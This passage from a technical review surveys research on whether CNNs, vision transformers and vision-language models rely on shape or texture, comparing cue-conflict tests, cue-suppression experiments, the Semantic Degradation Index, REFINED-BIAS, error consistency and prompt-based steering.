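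Changing the architecture while keeping the training the same has had much smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that replaced the convolutions with attention, the operation that vision transformers use to combine information from different parts of a picture. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 23.2%, and the attention version had 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 15% and 37%, within the usual range for CNNs. Among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a somewhat higher shape bias, but all favoured texture.

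By contrast, the shape bias of ResNet-50 alone ranges from 13%, for one of the training recipes in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), to the 90% that Lu and colleagues reached. A CNN's preference for texture therefore depends much more on the training images and how researchers alter them than on the architecture.

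## Do CNNs rely on texture? Tests that remove one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images measure a classifier's preference, meaning which cue determines its answer when shape and texture indicate different categories. Its reliance on a cue, which is how much accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures when that cue is weakened, has to be measured separately. In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a network that prefers texture in a conflict might still recognise the cat without its fur. Researchers who measured reliance directly have disagreed about whether CNNs depend more on shape or on texture, largely because it is hard to weaken two cues by the same amount.

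### How preference and reliance can differ

Suppose a network outputs the category with the most points, provided it has at least 2. In a photograph of a cat, the shape gives "cat" 2 points and the fur gives it 3. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network's shape bias is 0%. But removing the fur from the original photograph leaves "cat" with 2 points, which is still enough, so accuracy does not fall. If the minimum were 3 points, the network would fail every time the fur was removed, though its shape bias would still be 0%.

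Removal tests can also fail to detect a cue that the network uses. With the lower threshold in the example, the network uses both cues but can lose either one without making an error. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean that a cue is redundant rather than unused.

When two cues conflict, a network may not follow the more informative one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates predictivity, which is how well a feature indicates the category, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. Networks sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features because it is more available. Burgert and colleagues similarly argue that networks may follow texture in cue-conflict images because it is more conspicuous.

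### Objections to cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Later researchers have questioned whether the images used in these measurements present shape and texture fairly.

The texture in cue-conflict images contains pieces of shape. A boat made with the texture of chairs, for instance, can include parts of the chairs' outlines. Kim and colleagues tested how well the images separate the two cues by comparing networks' accuracy on each category of cue-conflict image with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings. If the shape cue conveyed whole shapes, categories that were easy to recognize as silhouettes should also have been easy in the cue-conflict images. But the cue-conflict results matched those for line drawings much better than those for silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to accuracy on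 the silhouettes and line drawings, as expected if the texture contained some shape.

Burgert and colleagues argue that texture also has an advantage even when a CNN has no preference for it, because texture covers the background as well as the object and CNNs combine evidence from across the image.

The two cues are also not equally easy to see. In an online survey by Kim and colleagues, 22 people tried to name both the shape and the texture category in each cue-conflict image. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Some combinations hide the shape instead, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. An observer's answer for a single image may therefore reflect which cue stayed clearer after mixing rather than which cue the observer prefers.

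The scoring also has problems. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. The scoring covers only the test's 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not one of the 16, the test counts the answer as "cat".

Kim and colleagues tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs. With the short list of categories, the networks' first answer matched the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 categories, it matched the shape in only 4% and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. For ResNet-50, however, switching from the short list to the full one lowered the shape bias only from 22% to 19%. The short list makes this network seem better at recognising the cues than it is, but does not explain its low shape bias.

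### Burgert and colleagues' suppression test

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They define texture as repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Shape covers contours and the arrangement of parts, both for the whole object (global shape) and for its pieces (local shape). They used four operations:

- **Global shape:** cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the tiles.
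- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges mostly intact.
- **Colour:** convert the picture to greyscale.

The test used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 broad categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of written names instead of icons. No one saw more than one version of the same picture. For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each broad category and accepted an answer only if the total exceeded 50%.

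The results are retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
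| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but only 28% when the researchers shuffled the small tiles. They concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. The result also held when they dropped the 50% rule and took the most probable category, with figures of 84% and 36%.

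Modern training raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy under local shuffling from 28% to 62% with no change of architecture. The network may not have learned to use broader information, however. Its training included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, so it had already seen pictures with abrupt straight seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training images and shuffled ones may have helped the pretrained networks. EfficientNet kept only 24%, although its training was also elaborate and included 300 million extra images.

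Burgert and colleagues also mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. These probably contain several clear cues that agree, so losing one would do less harm. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average retained accuracy was 62% with texture weakened and 24% with local shape weakened. Texture mattered more than the 16-category test suggests, although telling 1,000 categories apart also requires finer detail. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Recognizing zebras, spider's webs, corn and stone walls, among others, depended unusually little on local shape.

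### What shuffling does besides removing shape

Shuffling also creates straight seams that no photograph contains. Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by copying thin grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the original, without moving any tiles.

| Network | Grid | Grid lines only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
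| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 × 4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Full shuffling always did more damage than the lines, so seams cannot explain the whole effect. But the lines alone produced about half of the standard ResNet-50's loss with the finer grid, and most of the modern ResNet-50's loss with the coarser grid. The lines also interrupt contours a little, so part of their effect may be due to shape.

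Shuffling small tiles disturbs texture as well. BagNet-33, for example, classifies pictures from squares 33 pixels wide. If the tiles are 37 pixels wide, a 33-pixel square fits inside one in only 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical positions. Fewer than 2% of these squares therefore avoid a seam, compared with about 60% of squares 9 pixels wide. Seams would cut nearly all the patches used by a classifier that looked for fur in 33-pixel squares and ignored the animal's outline.

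Burgert and colleagues checked that shuffling preserves texture by comparing local contrast and fine detail before and after. Both scores were 1.000, but their formula replaces any value above 1 with 1, so the scores cannot reflect detail that the seams add.

### Local pieces and whole objects

The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when images were cut into nine tiles and shuffled, which destroys the object's layout but leaves large pieces intact. "Local shape" in this study therefore means something close to the fragments that BagNets use, such as a beak or part of a wheel, whereas Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with the contours of the entire object. Part of the disagreement comes from these different definitions, since a network that recognises birds by their beaks uses shape under the first but not the second.

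*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* isolates one cue, the arrangement of the whole object. An image generator makes 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly, and guessing achieves this less than 2% of the time. Both pictures use the same patches, so recognising patches individually is not enough.

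BagNets scored close to guessing. Training CNNs on stylised pictures raised their shape bias considerably but hardly changed this score. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes calculated to fool it, had the same effect. A higher shape bias therefore does not mean that a network makes better use of the whole object's layout.

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) replied to Burgert and colleagues by training small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either shape or texture alone. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the pictures by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both the conflict test and the removal test indicated a reliance on texture. The accompanying paper, *Position*, argues that reported evidence of shape bias usually reflects local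 fragments rather than an understanding of the whole object.

Kayyam attributes the preference for texture to the architecture of CNNs and doubts that more data can fix it. The experiment gives little support to this explanation, because a vision transformer and a simple network without convolutions also did better with texture alone. The pictures were only 28 pixels wide, and the two patterns tested may have been easier to learn than the two outlines. A version of the CNN in which fewer units were active at once used shape more, but the improvement did not carry over to textured handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

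### Medical and satellite images

Suppression needs no artificial mixtures of objects, so Burgert and colleagues could apply it to images that have no obvious "shape category" and "texture category". They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical datasets and five datasets of satellite or aerial photographs, and compared them with networks for everyday photographs. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on unaltered images, which made datasets with different numbers of categories comparable.

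Shuffling lowered accuracy most on everyday photographs. Removing colour lowered it substantially on most of the medical collections, presumably because colour helps to identify stained tissue and skin conditions. Chest X-rays were the exception, since they have no colour. Weakening texture lowered accuracy moderately on images of tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on images of retinas and skin.

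Removing texture lowered accuracy most on satellite and aerial images, with substantial drops in all five collections. Categories such as farmland and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns and have no single outline that defines them. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably.

Pretraining on ImageNet changed these results somewhat. On the satellite images, pretrained networks lost up to 7% more accuracy under shape suppression and up to 20% less under texture or colour suppression, so the same architecture can depend on different cues after different training. Comparing results across kinds of picture also has an advantage over comparing shape with texture, because it uses the same filter throughout. However, a filter that removes only surface detail from a photograph of a dog may erase whole rows of crops in a picture taken from above. A larger loss on satellite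 images may therefore partly reflect how much the filter removes, as well as which cue the network learned to use.

### Were the operations equally destructive?

A comparison between shape and texture is fair only if the operations that suppress each cue remove comparable amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the operations Burgert and colleagues used did not meet this condition.

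Burgert and colleagues' own validation figures give reason to doubt that their tests removed shape and texture equally. On a scale where 1 means no change, shuffling small tiles cut the shape score to 0.176, while the bilateral filter cut the texture score only to 0.521.

These scores are not on a common scale, though. The shape measures compare edges at matching positions, so they fall whenever edges move. Jiang and colleagues showed that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels lowers them considerably, although the object is just as recognisable. A score of 0.176 could therefore make shuffling seem more damaging than it is.

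The human results are better evidence. People lost 2% of their accuracy under the filter and 24% when the researchers shuffled small tiles, so shuffling was more destructive for them too. ResNet-50 lost 20% under the filter and 72% under shuffling. Whether it relies unusually heavily on shape or on texture depends on how one compares it with people. The difference between network and people is larger for shape, at about 49 points against 18 for texture. The ratio is larger for texture, since the network lost about ten times as much as people under the filter and three times as much under shuffling.

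### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues created the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) to compare operations on one scale. It estimates how much harder the categories are to tell apart after an operation, without using any of the networks being tested.

A program first divides each picture into 21 overlapping regions of different sizes and measures how much coarse and fine variation each region contains in each colour channel. Statistical methods then reduce these numbers to at most 15 dimensions, chosen to separate the 16 categories of unaltered pictures as well as possible. Every altered picture goes through the same steps, so each picture becomes a point z in one fixed space.

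If category k contains nₖ pictures with mean μₖ, and μ is the mean of all the pictures, the spread between categories is

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

and the spread within categories is

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²

where the inner sum runs over the pictures in category k. Categories are easy to separate when their means are far apart and the pictures in each lie close together, so Jiang and colleagues use the ratio

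J = S_B / S_W

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The index is the share of this ratio that the operation removes:

SDI = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean).

In a one-dimensional example, two cat pictures lie at 1 and 3 and two car pictures at 7 and 9. The category means are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5, so S_B = 2 × 3² + 2 × 3² = 36. Each picture lies 1 from its category's mean, so S_W = 4 and J = 36/4 = 9. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the cars to 6 and 8, S_B falls to 16, S_W stays at 4 and J falls to 4. The SDI is then 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

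Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs by the same procedure as Burgert and colleagues, but replaced both main operations. To suppress texture, they used Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels even across edges. To disrupt shape, they used grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly without creating seams. They applied each operation at many strengths, calculated the SDI each time, and compared retained accuracy where the two operations' SDI ranges overlapped.

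At similar SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. The researchers concluded that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape under these operations, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result. Five vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the CNNs under both operations. The transformers' internal features also remained better predictors of brain activity, measured in scans of eight people looking at photographs.

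### How much the matching explains

The reversal does not come from the matching alone. Jiang and colleagues also reported retained accuracy at one typical strength of each operation, before any matching:

| CNN | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

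Four of the five already lost more accuracy from blur, so replacing the operations was probably at least as important as matching their strength. At this setting, grid distortion reduced one of the shape measures to 0.015, compared with 0.147 for shuffled tiles in the earlier study. Yet ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under grid distortion and only 28% after shuffling. The two studies used differently trained networks, but the contrast confirms that these edge scores are a poor guide to how much an operation reduces accuracy.

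Smooth bending changes an object's proportions but keeps neighbouring parts connected, so many local contours survive, though distorted. Gaussian blur weakens local contours along with texture. In Burgert and colleagues' validation, the shape score was 0.662 after Gaussian blur and 0.796 after bilateral filtering. Some of the accuracy that CNNs lose under blur may therefore be due to the loss of local shape, the cue that Burgert and colleagues considered most important.

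The index also has weaknesses. It depends on whether the fixed measurements capture the information that a network would use. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but say that their conclusions still depend on the choice of features, operations, models and pictures. They also fitted the space, starting from up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures they used to calculate the clean score. The fit probably picks up chance differences that make the clean categories look more distinct than they would on new pictures, and an operation could raise the SDI simply by disturbing those differences.

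The index also cannot detect a change that shifts all pictures in the same way. If blurring added 10 to every value in the example above, the cats and cars would be just as far apart and the SDI would be 0. A network trained on sharp photographs might still fail, because its training data contained no values in that range. Two changes with the same SDI can therefore differ in how far they move pictures from the training data, and the larger loss under blur may partly be due to unusual image statistics.

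Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, studied ordinary photographs without editing or matching them. They recorded how a network classified thousands of pictures of pure texture, then assigned each ImageNet photograph the texture that produced the most similar outputs. For some categories, accuracy was up to 66% higher on photographs with the category's usual texture than on the rest. But if the network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, this method will tend to assign it a honeycomb-like texture, so the method itself partly creates the link between errors and unusual textures. The labels also contain information about what is in the pictures, since people choosing among four textures picked the same one as the method in 61% of cases.

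### REFINED-BIAS: showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues created REFINED-BIAS to fix the problems they had found in the cue-conflict test. It presents shape and texture in separate pictures and measures how well a network recognises each. This ability differs from both preference and reliance, because a network may be able to use a cue alone even if it does not need that cue in a normal photograph.

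The collection has 6,000 pictures, 300 for each of 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. For the shape pictures, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures, both much higher rates than for the cue-conflict images.

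The score uses the full list of 1,000 categories and gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct category is first in the network's ranking, the picture earns 1 point. If it is second, it earns 1/2, and if it is hundredth, 1/100. The average over all pictures is

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of the correct category for picture i. Three pictures with ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Kim and colleagues calculate shape and texture sensitivity separately, so a network can score well on both.

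| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 50.4% |

ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape and texture, despite its strong preference for texture when the two conflicted. Shape bias is a ratio, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better shape recognition. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16, but VGG-16 recognises shapes much better. VGG-16 scores lower because it also recognises textures better.

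Across the CNNs, shape sensitivity rose and texture sensitivity fell as the image area that can influence one of a network's final units increased. The BagNets fit this pattern by design. In the other networks, this area also tends to increase with depth, so the correlation does not prove that area is the cause.

Kim and colleagues also compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training:

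| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| A modern recipe that mixes pictures together | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Adversarial training with large changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The modern recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes, but shape bias barely changed because the network also got better at recognising textures. Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias, even though it made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures. Lowering the precision of a network's calculations also raised shape bias while reducing sensitivity to both cues. Among the 32 versions, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

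The two sensitivities are less comparable than they appear in the tables, because one comes from contour drawings of objects such as clocks and the other from patches of objects such as strawberries. If Kim and colleagues had chosen harder shapes or easier textures, ResNet-50's two scores would not have been nearly equal. The shape pictures are also white lines on black, which look very different from training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues abandoned line drawings because of the same problem. Choosing distinctive categories reduces it, but ImageNet-trained CNNs still named only 46% of the shape pictures correctly on average, compared with 63% of the texture pictures.

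The choice of categories also affected the comparison between training methods. Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether it showed a stronger shape preference after four kinds of training that they expected to encourage one. It did for all four, whereas the cue-conflict test and Burgert and colleagues' method did not show the increase for all four. With less distinctive categories, however, none of the four effects was statistically significant. The expectation is also questionable, since stylised training barely improved the recognition of whole-object layouts in the anagram test.

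### Claims that hold across the three studies

Standard CNNs trained on ImageNet use both shape and texture. Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. found that weakening either cue reduced accuracy, and Kim et al. found that ResNet-50 could often recognise objects from either one alone. It is therefore wrong to infer from cue-conflict images that CNNs ignore shape. The networks do favour texture when classifying those images, however, and none of the three studies contradicts this.

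These tests don't support a general ranking of the two cues. Local shape appears more important than texture when researchers suppress shape by shuffling small tiles and texture by filtering surfaces, but less important when they bend the picture to suppress shape and blur it to suppress texture. REFINED-BIAS gives the two cues almost equal scores for ResNet-50, but it uses a separate set of objects for each. A better test would first find the strengths at which shape and texture suppression reduce people's accuracy equally, then compare the networks at those strengths. It would need several operations for each cue, because any single operation also changes something else.

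Training can change how a CNN uses both cues, even when the architecture stays the same. Burgert and colleagues found large differences between versions of ResNet-50, as did Kim and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues' results do not conflict with this. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) produced such a change using event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so mostly capture edges. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while also teaching it to imitate a network trained on event-camera recordings of the same pictures.

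The new network chose the shape more often than an ordinary network did in cue-conflict images, and its accuracy fell faster as the researchers shuffled smaller and smaller image tiles. It also depended less on colour. Converting the photographs to greyscale lowered its accuracy from 69.7% to 64.6%, while the ordinary network's fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. Citing Burgert and colleagues, Kihara and colleagues describe the cue-conflict result as a shift in preference towards shape, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

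## Shape and texture preferences of very large models and vision-language models

The ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 22% was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. Some later models were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, and their scores are much closer to the human 96%. It is harder to establish why the scores rose and whether these models also recognise objects more like people do.

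### From ResNet-50 to ViT-22B

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four early vision transformers with a ResNet, a CNN trained on the same datasets. The transformers already had a higher shape bias, meaning they chose shape over texture more often.

CNNs can also rely more on shape if their filters cover more of the image. Most use filters three positions wide. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a CNN with filters up to 31 positions wide and reported that simply enlarging the filters raised the shape bias. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that CNNs whose final units draw on a larger image area recognise shapes better.

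The largest model in these comparisons is ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained it on about 4 billion images with semi-automatic labels from 30,000 categories. After further training on ImageNet, with pictures 384 pixels wide, it reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. The other model scores in the table come from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

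| Observer | Training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million, labelled | 22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million, labelled | 45% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 400 million, captioned | 21% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million, captioned | 60% |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion, labelled | 87% |

Gavrikov and colleagues also note that image generators, when researchers use them as classifiers, have reached roughly the human level.

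### Size, resolution, data or training objective

ViT-22B differs from the other models in size, data and training, so we can't tell from its score which of these mattered. Comparisons among CLIP models are more informative. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 of them, along with 44 that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet.

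Size alone does not explain the rise. Of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million captioned images, the larger ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54% and the smaller ViT-B/32 had 63%. Gavrikov and colleagues found that, within one CLIP family, a version with 5 billion parameters had a shape bias of 66% and one with 8 billion had 58%, although the larger version named either the shape or the texture slightly more often.

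The two models that Tu and colleagues compared also split pictures into patches of different sizes, 32 pixels wide in ViT-B/32 and 14 pixels wide in ViT-L/14. Smaller patches may make fine surface detail easier to use. In another of their comparisons, a ViT-B/32 scored 57.5%, while a ViT-B/16, which is about the same size but uses smaller patches, scored 47.3%.

Image resolution had a similar effect. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on larger and smaller versions of the ImageNet pictures. The larger pictures lowered the shape bias by 6 to 12 points in every pair, including a drop from 51% to 42% for the biggest model. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2 points, so a developer who chose the resolution by ImageNet accuracy would tend to get a model that relied more on texture when shape and texture conflicted.

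The clearest evidence about the training objective comes from fine-tuning the same CLIP models on the same ImageNet images in two ways, either with ordinary category labels or with CLIP's original objective of matching images with text.

| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Category labels | Matching images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.5% | 40.1% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.8% |

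The pictures were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot have caused the larger fall. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) similarly reports that language guidance during training shifted small models' answers from texture towards shape.

However, training a model to match images with text does not always produce a strong shape bias. The CLIP ResNet-50 has a shape bias of only 21%, slightly below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Tu and colleagues found a substantial shape bias in CLIP models with CNN encoders, but their set included newer CNN designs. Training on text is also not necessary for a strong shape bias, since ViT-22B learned from category labels and scored far higher than any of these CLIP models.

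Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, investigated why CLIP behaved unusually across 17 sets of altered images. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but this model was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own objective performed very badly. They concluded that the objective and the architecture matter in combination.

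How the amount of training data affects shape bias remains unclear. Geirhos and colleagues found that larger training sets improved accuracy on altered images more than newer architectures did, but that accuracy is a different measure from shape bias. None of these studies trained one architecture on increasing amounts of otherwise similar data and reported the shape bias at each step. The ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained on gradually sharpening pictures reached a shape bias of 90% with 1.5 million photographs, so a strong shape bias does not require a huge dataset.

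### Human-like scores and human-like errors

Two observers can have the same shape bias and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, which is how far two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

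and, if they actually agree on a share o of the pictures, error consistency is

κ = (o − c) / (1 − c).

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

The study compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 image sets, but their errors differed from people's. On five sets, including cue-conflict images, sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and CLIP's errors were the most human-like among the models trained on large collections. On the other twelve, which included changes of contrast, rotation and noise, more robust models did not make more human-like errors. Even models with very different architectures tended to fail on the same pictures, so the researchers suggest that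 models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

A high shape bias can be misleading. Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias, and the most strongly trained ones exceeded nearly all the other models. But these networks also became more vulnerable to random distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Shape bias can also rise without any change to the network. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* found that removing the texture from the background of cue-conflict images raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

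Tuli and colleagues also recorded which category a model confused with which. With 16 categories there are 240 possible confusions, such as calling a car a truck. The vision transformers resembled people more than the ResNet did in which categories they got wrong, but less in what they mistook those categories for. Fine-tuning the ResNet on pictures with added blur, noise and other changes raised its shape bias and made its errors less human-like. Ten people's errors spread over 240 types give only a rough picture of human confusions, so small differences on this measure may not mean much.

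Similarly, when Dehghani and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-22B at three image resolutions, the 384-pixel version had the 87% shape bias and the most human-like accuracy, but the 560-pixel version made the most human-like errors.

### Testing vision-language models on cue-conflict images

A VLM usually runs a picture through an image encoder, often one from CLIP, and passes the resulting features to a language model as a series of vectors called tokens. A preference for shape or texture in its answers could therefore come from either the encoder or the language model. Gavrikov and colleagues tested VLMs from 2023 and 2024 on the 1,200 cue-conflict images in two ways.

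In the multiple-choice test, the prompt listed the 16 categories with letters and instructed the model to reply with the letter of the one that best described the image. In the other test, the model wrote a short description of the image. A separate program then chose the category name closest in meaning to the description, while another language model listed every category the description mentioned.

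The table shows some of the results. "Named a cue" is the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| VLM | Shape bias, multiple choice | Named a cue | Shape bias, description | Named a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 67.7% | 80.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
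| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| Emu2-Chat | 52.9% | 75.1% | 59.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 53.6% | 52.7% |

Among models that could be tested both ways, the average shape bias was 61.6% in multiple choice and 63.9% in descriptions. Descriptions are harder to score because many mention none of the 16 categories, and the program still has to assign one. 60% of GPT-4V's descriptions mentioned none, and leaving them out raised its shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%.

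Gavrikov and colleagues concluded that VLMs only partly inherit their encoders' preferences and tend to favour shape more than vision-only models do. Their direct comparison of eleven VLMs with their own encoders only weakly supports the idea that adding a language model raises shape bias. The VLMs' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below their encoders' to 7.4 points above. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. Much of the VLMs' higher shape bias relative to a ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from their encoders.

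Individual answers did change between an encoder and the VLM built on it. Counting any answer other than the shape as an error, error consistency between the two ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. Even at the highest value, for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, one chose the shape and the other did not on roughly one picture in ten.

The language model also seems to discard one of the two cues, shape or texture. In three VLMs whose answer probabilities the researchers could read, one option received nearly all the probability, and the second most likely option usually didn't match the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture categories for only 17.7% of pictures.

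### How far prompts can shift the preference

Since a VLM takes instructions, a user can ask it to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture". Such prompts moved the answers in the expected direction, more easily towards texture than towards shape. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, each time giving it the shape bias and accuracy produced by its last prompt. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, prompts lowered the shape bias from 68% to 49% or raised it to 72%.

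The share of answers that named a cue hardly changed, so the prompts did not work merely by making the model fail on one cue. However, the search used the same images as the final measurement, which may have favoured prompts that happened to suit those images. The researchers presented the search as showing that such prompts exist.

Editing the pictures had much larger effects. Adding noise raised the same model's shape bias to 92%, and shuffling small tiles of the image lowered it to 6%. Both edits also made the model less likely to name either the shape or the texture. At high strength, noise destroys the texture and shuffling destroys the shape, rather than changing which of two visible cues the model prefers.

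People's answers are also hard to shift completely. When experimenters told people to ignore the shape, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

### Seven other cue conflicts

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, extended the method to seven conflicts, none of which is shape against texture. They combined photographs of different objects as follows:

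- **Left and right, top and bottom:** two pictures side by side, or one above the other. These are two separate conflicts.
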